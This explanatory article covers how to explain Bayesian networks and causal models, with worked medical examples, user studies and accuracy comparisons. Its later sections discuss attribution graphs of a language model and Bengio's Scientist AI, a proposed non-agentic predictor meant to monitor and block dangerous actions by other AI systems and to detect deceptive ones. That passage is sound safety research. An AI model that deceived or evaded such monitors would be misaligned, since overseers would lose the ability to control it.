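
The amount of computation depends mostly on the size of the largest group. Treewidth is the number of variables in that group minus one, when the grouping is chosen to keep the largest group as small as possible. ASIA has a treewidth of 2, so its largest group has three variables and eight combinations. A chain of 1,000 variables has a treewidth of 1, so its largest group has only two variables. But a densely connected network with a treewidth of 30 needs a table with 2³¹ (about two billion) entries, and each additional variable in the group doubles that number.

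Exact inference is NP-hard in general, so people who use large, dense networks often have to use approximate inference. They can still read each table, but the probability they get may be an estimate.

### Three things to explain

Yuan and colleagues distinguish three tasks that are all called explaining a Bayesian network. Explaining the model means presenting the knowledge it contains so that experts can check it, for instance with software that shows how strong each relation is. Explaining the evidence means finding what accounts for an observation, such as an abnormal X-ray. Explaining the reasoning means showing how the evidence led to the network's answer, such as why the probability of cancer rose from 0.055 to 0.489.

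An explanation can answer one question well but not another. For example, "She has lung cancer" might explain an abnormal X-ray, but it does not help a doctor understand why a tuberculosis test changed the network's conclusion.

### Finding what accounts for the evidence

The most probable explanation is the combination of values for all the unobserved variables that has the highest probability given the evidence. For an abnormal X-ray in ASIA, it matches the patient described earlier, a smoker with cancer, bronchitis and shortness of breath but no tuberculosis or visit to Asia. The joint probability of this combination and the X-ray is 0.026, and the probability of an abnormal X-ray is 0.110, so the combination has a probability of about 24% given the X-ray. There is therefore about a 76% chance that some part of it is wrong.

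It also includes facts that do not help explain the X-ray. A search over only the three diseases returns cancer and bronchitis without tuberculosis, with a probability of 28%. Bronchitis is included because, in this network, most patients with cancer smoke and most smokers have bronchitis.

The result can also depend on how finely the person building the network divides a variable. Yuan and colleagues give the example of Mr Smith, who has survived his holiday. He had an 80% chance of being healthy. If healthy, he had a 90% chance of going hiking, with a 99% chance of survival. If unhealthy, he had an 80% chance of staying at home, with a 90% chance of survival. The most probable explanation for his survival is that he was healthy and went hiking, with a joint probability of 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.99 ≈ 0.71. But if the network lists 100 equally likely trails instead of a single "hiking" option, the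 probability for each trail is only about 0.007, even though his overall chance of hiking is unchanged. The most probable explanation is then that he was unhealthy and stayed at home, at 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.14.

Yuan and colleagues propose the most relevant explanation instead. It can mention any subset of the target variables, and it is the one that maximises the generalised Bayes factor:

GBF(x; e) = P(e | x) / P(e | not x)

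Here e is the evidence and x is the proposed explanation. For cancer, the score is 0.98 / 0.0597 ≈ 16.4. Tuberculosis scores 9.7 and bronchitis 1.25, so cancer is the best explanation of the X-ray. Adding bronchitis to cancer lowers the score to about 12.0, because bronchitis does not make an abnormal X-ray more likely in a patient who already has cancer, so the method leaves it out. For Mr Smith's survival, the method gives "healthy" as the explanation with either way of modelling the trails.

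The score also accounts for explaining away. If the doctor already knows that the patient has tuberculosis, the score for cancer falls from 16.4 to 1, which means cancer no longer helps to explain the X-ray.

However, an explanation with a high score can still be unlikely, because the score measures how much the evidence multiplies the odds. Tuberculosis starts from a very low probability, so even with a score of 9.7 it is only 9% likely after the X-ray. A doctor deciding what to treat needs this probability as well as the score.

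Searching for the most relevant explanation can also be slow. If each disease can be present, absent or left out of the explanation, three diseases give 3³ − 1 = 26 possible explanations, and 30 diseases give about 200 trillion. Adding one variable at a time is faster but can miss causes that work only in combination. In an electrical circuit that Yuan and colleagues analyse, the best explanation for a current is that two particular gates are both faulty. Two step-by-step methods missed this pair because they started with a different gate.

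### Tracing the reasoning

*Strategies for Generating Micro Explanations for Bayesian Belief Networks* (Sember and Zukerman, 1989) describes an early mechanism for explaining why the probabilities at a single node changed. In one example, new evidence raises the causal support for the first of three competing hypotheses by 10%, but the probability of that hypothesis falls from 0.452 to 0.429. The mechanism explains that the probability fell because support for the second hypothesis rose by more than 20% and other evidence had practically ruled out the third.

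Sember and Zukerman call such explanations "concocted" because they give one influence that accounts for the change and leave out others that may matter. The researchers chose this approach because an explanation covering every hypothesis would be much longer, and a network may have many nodes to explain.

Sevilla's method follows evidence across several nodes. A factor argument is a route, or several joined routes, along which evidence reaches the variable of interest. At each table on the way, the method calculates the effect on the next variable, Y:

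effect on Y = Σ (φ × Δ₁ × … × Δₙ) / Σ φ

Here φ is the probability table and each Δ is a set of weights representing the evidence received so far. Both sums run over all the variables in the table except Y.

Suppose the patient has an abnormal X-ray and no tuberculosis. The X-ray favours "tuberculosis or cancer" by 0.98 to 0.05, or 19.6 to 1. With tuberculosis ruled out, all of this evidence supports cancer. Multiplying the prior odds of cancer, 0.055 to 0.945, by 19.6 gives odds of about 1.14 to 1, or a probability of 0.533, which is exactly right.

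The strength of an argument is the natural logarithm of these odds, here 2.98, which software turns into words. In *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues, 2024), a step with a strength between 1 and 10 makes a conclusion "strongly" more likely, and one between 0.5 and 1 "moderately" more likely. The explanation would therefore be that the abnormal X-ray makes "tuberculosis or cancer" strongly more likely, and that this, together with the absence of tuberculosis, makes cancer strongly more likely.

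Several routes may connect the evidence to the conclusion. To determine which to present together, the method multiplies their separate effects and compares the product with their joint effect. Suppose C is true only when A and B are both true. Learning A gives odds of 3 to 1 in favour of C, and so does learning B. The product is 9 to 1, but learning both makes C certain. Two separate arguments would understate this joint effect, so the method combines them into one.

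### When the explanation differs from the network

The formula for these steps is a heuristic, and its results can be badly wrong even in ASIA. Suppose the doctor has the abnormal X-ray but has not tested for tuberculosis. Calculated by hand, Sevilla's formula gives odds of only 1.96 to 1.03 in favour of cancer, which raises its probability from 0.055 to about 0.10. The correct answer is 0.489. The formula uses only the table for "tuberculosis or cancer", so tuberculosis counts as equally likely to be present or absent, although its probability based on the rest of the network is about 1%. The explanation would tell the doctor that the X-ray makes cancer "moderately" more likely, but the exact change has a strength of 2.80, well into the "strongly" range.

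Sevilla measured the errors on 200 random questions about ASIA, using message passing as the reference. The probabilities from the arguments were off by 7.8 percentage points on average, compared with 17.2 points when ignoring the evidence altogether. The median errors were much closer, at 5.0 and 5.5 points, so most of the improvement came from avoiding very large errors. In the worst 5% of questions, the probabilities from the arguments were still off by about 28 points or more. The reference was also imperfect, since message passing is only approximate when a network has loops.

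Sevilla and colleagues later tested the method on seven networks with 5 to 37 variables and found average errors between 0.07 and 0.14. The rank correlation with message passing was at least 0.92, so the probabilities from the arguments were usually in roughly the right order. The evidence tended to appear stronger in the arguments than it was, unlike in the example of the untested patient. The number of possible routes grows extremely fast, and the researchers recommend the method for networks of around 20 variables with a treewidth of 2.

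These explanations are therefore post-hoc in the same sense as a LIME explanation of a neural network. They are simpler than the model's own calculation and can disagree with it, even though the Bayesian network's tables are a faithful account of the model. Rudin's objection to explanations that stand in for a black box also applies here if the user cannot tell when the explanation is wrong.

The user of a small Bayesian network can check a conclusion by removing a piece of evidence and seeing exactly how the probability changes. For the patient with an abnormal X-ray and no tuberculosis, removing the X-ray lowers the probability of cancer from 0.533 to 0.055, while removing the tuberculosis result lowers it only to 0.489. This shows how much each result matters given the other, but not the route by which either affected the answer.

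### What users said about the explanations

Researchers disagree about how easy Bayesian networks are to understand. *Tree–Hillclimb Search*, which uses one to assess military threats, claims that the graph lets non-technical people grasp the system's associations intuitively. In *Explanation from Specification*, Naik and Turán (2020) say the network clearly represents how variables depend on each other, but think its inference is hard to interpret for people who don't know the details of probabilistic reasoning. *Individuals vs. BARD* reports that the developers of BARD, an online system for collaborative reasoning, added automatic text explanations because the interactions between pieces of evidence can be difficult to understand in complex networks.

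Butz, Schulz and colleagues (2021), in *What is understandable in Bayesian network explanations?*, asked 20 people to interpret a network about a homicide case. Eight had never heard of Bayesian networks, nine had heard of them and three had basic knowledge. The participants saw the network itself and the output of four explanation methods:

- "Tree" arranged chains of reasoning as a diagram of arguments.
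- "Scenario" grouped the evidence into possible stories about the crime.
- "Table" listed the important evidence, the variables it passed through and its effect on them, in three levels.
- "Language" described the most probable explanation in sentences.

Thirteen of the 20 participants could not draw a conclusion from "Table", and several were confused by its levels. "Scenario" did best, with 12 reaching a conclusion without doubts. Eleven thought the network itself gave the most insight, compared with four for "Scenario" and three for "Language", but participants often asked what the arrows, colours and percentages meant.

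The study measured whether people felt they understood, not whether their conclusions were right. A coherent story about a murder might make people confident even if they have not followed the probabilities. Butz and colleagues also acknowledge that the homicide network came from the paper that introduced the scenario method, which may have favoured that method. The result for "Table" is more useful as a warning, because an explanation has failed if most people cannot draw any conclusion from it, even if those who can are right. The group's longer study, *Investigating the understandability of XAI methods for enhanced user experience* (2022), also compared four approaches by surveying perceived understanding.

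Sevilla and colleagues tested factor arguments on ASIA with 25 people from their professional network, mostly in computer science and engineering. Only two were experienced users of Bayesian networks. The researchers excluded four participants who had misunderstood the task or rushed through it. Each participant saw two scenarios, explained in three ways. The simplest explanation stated how the probability had changed and showed the network before and after. The incremental method, which comes from the same line of research as "Table", listed the evidence that did and did not support the change. The first two rows of the table give average ratings out of 5, and the last gives the number of votes.

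| Measure | Before and after | Factor arguments | Incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to follow | 3.63 | 3.83 | 2.93 |
| Helped understanding | 3.24 | 4.10 | 3.15 |
| Voted most helpful | 9 | 27 | 5 |

Factor arguments were clearly better for perceived understanding, but they were not significantly easier to follow than the simplest explanation. Some participants thought they contained too much detail, while others found the detail useful. In 19 of 36 responses about combining methods, participants favoured factor arguments together with the before-and-after figures.

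This is reasonable evidence that people who are comfortable with technical material like to see the steps. It is weaker evidence about doctors, who might use much larger networks. The 41 votes also came from only 21 people, and the researchers were evaluating their own method. As in the homicide study, participants rated their own understanding. They did not have to predict how a new test result would change the answer, which would have shown whether they had grasped explaining away. Someone could rate factor arguments highly without noticing that the probabilities the arguments imply are wrong.

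*Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations* (2025) describes an experiment with a tool that explains a network's reasoning in words while colouring and animating the corresponding parts of the graph. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand, following templates, so the experiment tests their best designs rather than the output of a fully automatic system.

*From the Task Boundaries of Narrative Text to Structural Anchoring, Uncertainty Triggers* (2026) reports two studies of explanations built on a causal graph. A controlled study with 240 people tested whether presenting the facts as a story helps, and on which tasks. The plain and story versions used the same graph, numbers and results, which makes it easier to separate the effect of wording from that of content. In the other study, 24 people could browse the graph and both kinds of text freely. They used the graph and the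 results of interventions to work out the structure, then turned to the text when they were unsure about a particular point. The paper concludes that designers should give users the format that suits their current difficulty, instead of looking for one that is best for everyone.

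## What a causal graph adds

In the ASIA network, an arrow runs from smoking to lung cancer, and most readers will take it to mean that smoking causes cancer. If the arrow ran from cancer to smoking instead, the tables would list the probability of cancer as 0.055 and the probability of smoking as 0.909 for people with cancer and 0.476 for people without it. Each combination of smoking and cancer has the same probability in both versions, so they fit any set of patient records equally well.

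Read causally, the two networks make different predictions about what would happen if a government stopped everyone from smoking. The original network predicts that the probability of cancer would fall to 0.01, its value for non-smokers. The reversed network predicts that it would stay at 0.055, because in that network smoking is only a result of cancer. *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) uses the same two variables as an example and mentions another possibility, that something unobserved causes both.

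Verma and Pearl (1990) gave a graphical test for whether two graphs are equivalent in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*. If the records include every variable, two graphs imply the same independences when they link the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, which are variables where arrows from two unlinked variables meet. In ASIA, reversing the arrow from cancer to "tuberculosis or cancer" would remove a collider and imply that the two diseases are dependent before any X-ray, which could be refuted with patient records. Reversing the arrow between smoking and cancer would leave the implied independences unchanged, so patient records couldn't be used to tell which direction is correct.

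### Seeing, doing and imagining

A causal graph's arrows state which variables would change if someone set another from outside. A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable, which computes its value from its parents and a noise term U that stands for everything the graph leaves out. For patients who may or may not receive a treatment, the equations might be

severity = f(U₁)

treatment = g(severity, U₂)

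death = h(severity, treatment, U₃)

An intervention, written do(treatment = yes), replaces the equation for treatment with "yes" for every patient and leaves the other equations unchanged. Severity then no longer influences who receives treatment.

*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) uses medical questions to illustrate the difference between seeing, doing and imagining. Observed probabilities are enough to work out how likely a disease is given a symptom. Whether aspirin will cure a headache is a question about an intervention. Whether it was the aspirin that stopped the headache is a counterfactual question, because it compares what happened with what would have happened to the same person without the aspirin.

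Observed data alone are usually not enough to answer the last two questions. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a proof that this holds for almost all structural causal models. A graph can supply some of the further assumptions needed. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) shows that the graph and the observed probabilities together determine the effect of every intervention if the graph is right and the noise terms are independent. Independent noise terms rule out hidden common causes.

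### A treatment that looks harmful

Suppose doctors give a treatment mostly to the patients who are most ill.

| Patients | Share of all patients | Share who receive treatment | Death rate with treatment | Death rate without treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 50% | 80% | 30% | 40% |
| Mild | 50% | 20% | 5% | 10% |

The treatment lowers the death rate in both groups. But 80% of the patients who receive it are severe, so their overall death rate is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% = 25%. Only 20% of the untreated patients are severe, so theirs is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% = 16%. Comparing only the overall rates makes the treatment appear to increase deaths.

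The adjustment formula corrects for this by giving each severity group its share of all patients:

observed: P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, z) × P(z | x)

adjusted: P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) × P(z)

Here x is the treatment, y is death and z is severity. If every patient received the treatment, 17.5% would die (0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5%). If nobody did, 25% would die (0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10%). The treatment therefore prevents 7.5 deaths per 100 patients.

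The formula is valid if the treatment affects nothing in z and z blocks every path between treatment and death that starts with an arrow into the treatment. Each severity group must also contain both treated and untreated patients, or the records will lack a death rate that the formula needs.

Now suppose a hospital trains a predictor on these records but leaves out severity. The predictor returns 0.25 for treated patients and 0.16 for untreated ones. Relative to the average of 0.205 across all past patients, a treated patient's SHAP score for treatment is +0.045. This score describes the predictor accurately, since the predictor does raise its estimate for treated patients. But a doctor would be wrong to infer from it that withholding treatment would save lives.

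If the hospital adds severity to the predictor, the marginal SHAP score for treatment in a treated, severe patient becomes −0.04. A partial dependence plot would then give the correct 17.5% and 25%, because it averages over all patients' severities just as the adjustment formula does. This works only because severity is the right variable to adjust for. If the predictor also used blood pressure measured the day after treatment, the plot would hold blood pressure fixed and miss any benefit the treatment had through changing it. The analyst could not tell from the plot whether it had adjusted for the right variables.

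### What would have happened to one patient

*Causal programming* (2018) gives a version of the adjustment formula for the patients who received the treatment. It weights the death rate without treatment at each level of severity by the share of treated patients at that level. The result is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34%, the share of these patients who would have died without treatment. Of those treated, 25% died, so the treatment saved nine in every hundred.

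Questions about one person are harder. Suppose a severely ill patient received the treatment and died, and her family asks whether she would have lived without it. To answer this with a structural causal model, the software uses what happened to narrow down her noise term, sets her treatment to none, and recomputes the outcome with the same noise.

Whether the patient would have survived without treatment depends on the equation for death. In one possible model, each severe patient has a random number between 0 and 1, and dies if it is below 0.30 with treatment or below 0.40 without. This patient died with treatment, so her number must be below 0.30, and she would certainly have died without treatment too. In another model, each patient has two independent numbers, one used with treatment and the other without. We then can't infer anything about her second number from her death, so she would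 have had a 60% chance of surviving without treatment.

Both models match the table. Even a randomised trial could not distinguish them because, as *Causal programming* points out, nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient. An analyst can check a counterfactual about a predictor, however, by running the same patient through it twice.

### Pneumonia patients with asthma

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe a case in which a misleading association nearly affected patients. A project in the mid-1990s trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted features. (AUC measures how well a model ranks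 patients by risk, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.)

But a less accurate program that learned readable rules had found that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that fewer of them died than in the general population. If a hospital had used the prediction to send them home, they would have lost the care that lowered their risk of dying.

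The researchers knew several ways to correct what the neural networks had learned about asthma, such as retraining them without asthmatic patients. They rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what similar patterns the networks might have learned about other groups, such as pregnant women. They chose logistic regression instead, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct it by changing the weight.

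Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a new kind of readable model to 14,199 patients from the project. The model adds up a separate curve for each of 46 features, plus ten terms for pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The asthma pattern appeared again, and the curves also showed lower risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that these patients also receive earlier or more aggressive care.

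The causal structure here differs from the treatment example, where severity influenced both treatment and death. Asthma leads to intensive care, which lowers the risk of death, and the 46 features do not record that care. The model therefore estimates how likely a patient is to die given the care that similar patients usually receive, but the hospital needs to know how likely the patient is to die if sent home, P(death | features, do(outpatient)). Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that the same model is good for a health insurer but needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment.

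Reading the model showed the researchers that something was wrong, but they needed outside knowledge about intensive care to understand it. A SHAP score for asthma might have revealed the same pattern in the neural network, but with the readable model they could also inspect every term and change one. Deleting the asthma term makes asthma irrelevant to the prediction, while Caruana and colleagues believe that asthmatic patients face a much higher risk without hospital care. An expert can redraw the term so that asthma raises the predicted risk, but the records contain little evidence about by how much.

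### Where the arrows come from

Experts draw many causal graphs from what they know about a subject. The order of events often helps, since an illness that began before the treatment can't be a result of it.

Getting an arrow wrong can reverse a conclusion. Suppose the hospital's records don't show when doctors assessed severity, and an analyst draws an arrow from treatment to severity. This graph fits the records exactly as well as the original. But it makes severity an effect of the treatment, so the analyst should not adjust for it and would take the raw difference in death rates, 25% versus 16%, as the treatment's effect. The analyst would then conclude that treating everyone causes nine deaths per 100 patients, whereas the original graph implies that it prevents 7.5.

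Researchers can settle the matter by assigning the treatment at random. Severity then cannot influence who receives it, and the death rates will be near 17.5% and 25%. *Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Inferring Causal Structure* (2021) notes more generally that interventions can help distinguish graphs that observational data cannot. However, Caruana and colleagues point out that randomising care is often unethical in medicine.

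Discovery algorithms try to infer the graph from data. One common approach starts with a link between every pair of variables and removes a link if the two are independent given some of the others. It then identifies colliders, the variables where arrows meet. The result is usually a set of equivalent graphs, and choosing among them requires assumptions about the form of the equations or the distribution of the noise.

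Such an algorithm also assumes that effects do not cancel out exactly. If a drug prevented as many deaths through one mechanism as it caused through another, the algorithm would remove the link between the drug and death. Many algorithms also assume that the records include every common cause, which researchers generally cannot confirm from the records alone.

If nobody had recorded severity, we could learn very little about the treatment from the data alone. Patients who were treated and died make up 12.5% of all patients. With treatment, the untreated half might all have survived or all have died, so the death rate if everyone were treated could be anywhere from 12.5% to 62.5%. If nobody were treated, it could be anywhere from 8% to 58%. A graph that leaves out severity replaces these ranges with single figures, 25% and 16%, and both are wrong.

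### Readable causal models for decisions

*A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support* (Zapata Gonzalez, 2026) combines a causal graph with readable equations. The analyst supplies the graph and fits a model for each variable that has parents, using only those parents as inputs. To answer a what-if question, the software changes one variable and follows the arrows from it, feeding each model's prediction into the next.

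The first experiment used a simulated factory with known equations. Batch size affected both the number of workers and energy consumption, but the number of workers had no effect on energy consumption. Because the two were correlated, models trained on all the variables gave the number of workers substantial importance. This was true of the SHAP scores for a black box and of two readable models, one that adds up curves and one that searches for a short formula.

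Zapata Gonzalez then asked what energy consumption would be if every batch had 300 units. The table gives total error as a percentage of total true consumption.

| Model | Without the graph | With the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Short formula | 42.4% | 0.3% |
| Sum of curves | 10.2% | 0.4% |
| Random forest | 8.7% | 0.7% |
| Linear regression | 41.5% | 6.2% |

The second experiment used four benchmark datasets with four to nine variables. The graph made little difference to ordinary predictions. For what-if questions, it helped every type of model, lowering the median error from 112–116% to 104–109%, but a model that always answered zero would have an error of 100%. These results do not support the paper's conclusion that the causal models enable reliable what-if analysis.

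Both experiments also gave the causal models the true graph. Zapata Gonzalez acknowledges that real users rarely have it, but did not test what happens when the graph is wrong. The factory results therefore show what a causal model can achieve under favourable conditions. Zapata Gonzalez also did not ask users whether they could follow the equations.

### A graph of a network's computation

Researchers also draw causal graphs of the computation inside a trained network. Each node is a part of the computation, and an arrow from one node to another means that changing the first would change the second. Such a graph can be entirely correct about the network even if what the network has learned about the world is false.

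In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) drew graphs of this kind, called attribution graphs, for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model their employer, Anthropic, released in October 2024. They first trained a replacement for parts of the network. The replacement uses 30 million features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas.

For each prompt, the researchers added "error nodes" to make up the difference between the replacement network and the original. They kept the original's attention patterns fixed and calculated how strongly the active features affected each other and the output. They then removed the weaker connections and manually grouped features with related meanings.

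One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer "Austin". It also showed a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the original model answered "Sacramento".

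A network is much easier to experiment on than a group of patients, because researchers can set its internal values directly and run the same prompt with and without the change. But its size makes it hard to analyse. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They warn that finding no sign of danger with this method would be only modest evidence that a model is safe, because the method could easily have missed the relevant computation.

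They describe the method as a stepping stone and expect to replace it with significantly different methods. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced a library that produces attribution graphs for models with public parameters. According to PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page, users can also set features to chosen values and see how the output changes, so other researchers can check a graph's predictions on these models.

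An attribution graph of a pneumonia network might show exactly how asthma lowers the predicted risk, but the hospital would still not know what would happen to asthmatic patients if it sent them home.

### Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a general AI system that explains the world through explicit theories. They call it Scientist AI, and their main aim is safety. They want a system that makes predictions without pursuing goals, so that people can use it for research or to block dangerous actions by other AI systems. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would answer questions by averaging over the theories:

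P(answer | data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | theory)

The two graphs in the treatment example can serve as theories. Suppose the system assigns a probability of 90% to the graph in which severity influences treatment and 10% to the graph in which treatment influences severity. Its estimate of the death rate if everyone received treatment would be 0.9 × 17.5% + 0.1 × 25% = 18.25%. More hospital records of the same kind would not change the two probabilities, because the records are equally probable under both graphs. Averaging makes the system's uncertainty about causes explicit, but reducing that uncertainty takes an experiment or other outside knowledge.

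A system that answers general questions cannot list every possible theory, so Bengio and colleagues propose training neural networks to approximate the average over them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, more specific design in which a neural network estimates the probability that a statement in ordinary language is true. The training data separate "someone claimed X" from X itself, so that the network learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. A component called the Explainer can propose intermediate statements, and the system averages its answer over them.

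Users could read these statements as reasons for the answer. Scientist AI would still not be inherently interpretable, because a neural network would supply the probabilities. The network can also produce an answer without any intermediate statements.

The 2026 paper argues that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. It proves that

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with similar training error, and C is the most by which training can increase that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require coordinated errors across many answers. They expect C to be small because training never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its answers. Both claims still need evidence from a trained system, since the theorem itself does not show that either number is small.

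They also consider the objection that most text outside mathematics and science consists of claims nobody has verified, so the network might never learn to judge what is true. They reply that the Explainer must always consider whether a claim is true when explaining why someone made it, but concede that whether this works in practice is an empirical question. Exact Bayesian inference is infeasible, so the system would need safety margins and would have to decline to answer when too uncertain.

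The proof does not cover misuse, mistakes due to missing data, or larger systems that use the predictor to act. The paper sets out requirements for separating claims from facts but does not give a complete algorithm for doing so. Cost is another obstacle. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes Bengio as saying that a system guarding an AI agent must be at least as smart as the agent, which would take resources on the scale of the leading AI companies.

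Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to 300 million Canadian dollars. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*, published that November, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

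## What constraining a network's structure costs in accuracy

A structural constraint restricts the form a model may take, such as which arrows a Bayesian network can have. Leaving out arrows keeps the network small enough to read, but each missing arrow is an assumption that may be false. A constraint that rules out a real pattern can make predictions less accurate, though constraints also leave fewer numbers to estimate from the data, which can improve accuracy.

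### Two sources of error

Let R(f) be a model's average error on new cases, and R* the lowest error that any model could achieve with the same features. Let f_best be the best model that satisfies the constraint, and f_trained the one that training actually finds. Then

R(f_trained) − R* = [R(f_best) − R*] + [R(f_trained) − R(f_best)]

The first bracket is the accuracy lost because the model's form is too restrictive to fit the truth, and more data does not reduce it. The second is the accuracy lost by estimating parameters from limited data. This loss shrinks as the data grow and is usually larger for models with more parameters.

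Suppose a classifier uses ten yes-or-no features. A full table of how often each combination occurs among patients with a disease has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 entries. They must sum to 1, so the table needs 1,023 parameters for each class. Naive Bayes, the simplest Bayesian network classifier, assumes that the features are independent within each class:

P(x₁, …, x₁₀ | class) = P(x₁ | class) × … × P(x₁₀ | class)

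It therefore needs only 10 parameters per class.

If the records contain 1,000 patients with the disease, naive Bayes uses all of them to estimate how common each symptom is, with a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. The full table has more entries than there are patients. Even if every combination of symptoms were equally common, about 38% of the entries would have no patients, and simple counting would give those combinations a probability of zero.

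### Counting the same evidence twice

Naive Bayes goes wrong when features within a class are not independent. Suppose the odds that a patient has a disease are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. She has a symptom that is four times as common in people with the disease as in people without it (a likelihood ratio of 4). Multiplying the odds by 4 gives 1 to 1, or 50%.

Suppose the records list the same symptom twice, once as "fever" and once as "high temperature". The second entry adds no information, but naive Bayes multiplies the odds by 4 again. The odds become 4 to 1, and the probability rises to 80%.

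If the doctor only needs to know whether the disease is more likely than not, an exaggerated probability does no harm unless it changes the answer. For example, suppose the patient also has a negative blood test, which is a third as common in people with the disease as in people without it. The correct odds of disease are then 1 to 3, or 25%, but naive Bayes gives 4 to 3, or 57%.

Tree-augmented naive Bayes, or TAN, relaxes the assumption by letting each feature depend on the class and on one other feature. The algorithm first measures how strongly each pair of features is associated within the classes:

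I(Xᵢ; Xⱼ | C) = Σ P(xᵢ, xⱼ, c) × log [P(xᵢ, xⱼ | c) / (P(xᵢ | c) × P(xⱼ | c))]

With ten features, there are 45 possible links between pairs. The algorithm joins the features into the tree whose links have the largest total association. It points these links away from one feature, the root, and adds an arrow from the class to every feature, then fills in the probability tables by counting cases.

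With ten yes-or-no features, the root needs one parameter per class and the other nine need two each, for a total of 19 per class. In the fever example, TAN links "fever" and "high temperature". In the table for "high temperature", it is present whenever "fever" is, with or without the disease, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability of disease stays at 50%. TAN still cannot fully represent a symptom that depends on two others jointly, as shortness of breath does in ASIA.

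### Early comparisons

Cheng and Greiner (2013) tested four kinds of network on eight standard datasets in *Comparing Bayesian Network Classifiers*, a 1999 conference paper later put online. The two less constrained kinds both let the features form any graph without cycles. One always keeps an arrow from the class to every feature, while the other treats the class as an ordinary variable and drops features judged irrelevant. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions on the five largest datasets.

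| Task | Training cases | Naive Bayes | TAN | Free graph, class linked to all features | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 32,561 | 84.18 | 86.01 | 85.82 | 86.11 |
| Ranking nursery applications | 8,640 | 90.32 | 91.71 | 93.08 | 89.72 |
| Edible mushrooms | 5,416 | 95.79 | 99.82 | 100 | 99.30 |
| Chess endings | 2,130 | 87.34 | 92.50 | 94.18 | 94.65 |
| Boundaries in DNA | 2,000 | 94.27 | 93.59 | 88.28 | 79.09 |

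TAN beat naive Bayes on seven of the eight datasets. On the chess endings, too much restriction hurt accuracy, and the error rate fell by more than half when the network was allowed more arrows. But on the DNA data, which had 60 features and only 2,000 cases, the unrestricted network did 15 points worse than naive Bayes, and Cheng and Greiner found that its structure was very complex.

They fixed this without returning to a simpler structure. The learning algorithm adds an arrow when the association between two variables exceeds a threshold, so they chose the threshold that worked best on cases held back from training. The unrestricted network's accuracy on DNA rose from 79.09% to 95.95%. An analyst who can tune a model's complexity this way has less need for a fixed constraint to prevent overfitting, though the resulting graph may be harder to read.

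### Predicting atrial fibrillation

In *Integrating Knowledge Graphs and Bayesian Networks*, Nzomo and Moodley (2025) compared networks based on medical knowledge with one learned from data for predicting atrial fibrillation, a common heart rhythm disorder. They selected 2,242 patients from a Boston hospital's records, all with at least three visits. Half eventually received the diagnosis, and for that half they used only data from before it.

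They built three networks:

- The knowledge-driven network sorts 16 risk factors into five groups, such as lifestyle and other diseases. Each group feeds a summary node with the values low, medium and high, and the summary nodes determine the patient's risk. The strength of each factor comes from published research.
- The hybrid network has the same graph, but the strengths come from the hospital's records.
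- For the data-driven network, an algorithm learned both the arrows and the probabilities from the records.

In the table, recall is the share of patients with the condition whom the network flagged, and precision is the share of flagged patients who had it. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

| Network | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-driven | 61.02% | 41.26% | 67.65% | 51.25% | 0.74 |
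| Data-driven | 78.40% | 82.96% | 75.82% | 79.23% | 0.84 |
| Hybrid | 75.95% | 87.00% | 71.06% | 78.23% | 0.80 |

The data-driven network was 17 points more accurate than the knowledge-driven one, but little of that gap came from the difference between their graphs. The hybrid network has the same graph as the knowledge-driven one and was nearly 15 points more accurate than it. Most of the loss therefore came from the published risk figures, which fit these patients poorly. For example, one published score gives men an 84% higher risk than women, but sex was only weakly associated with the condition in the hospital's records.

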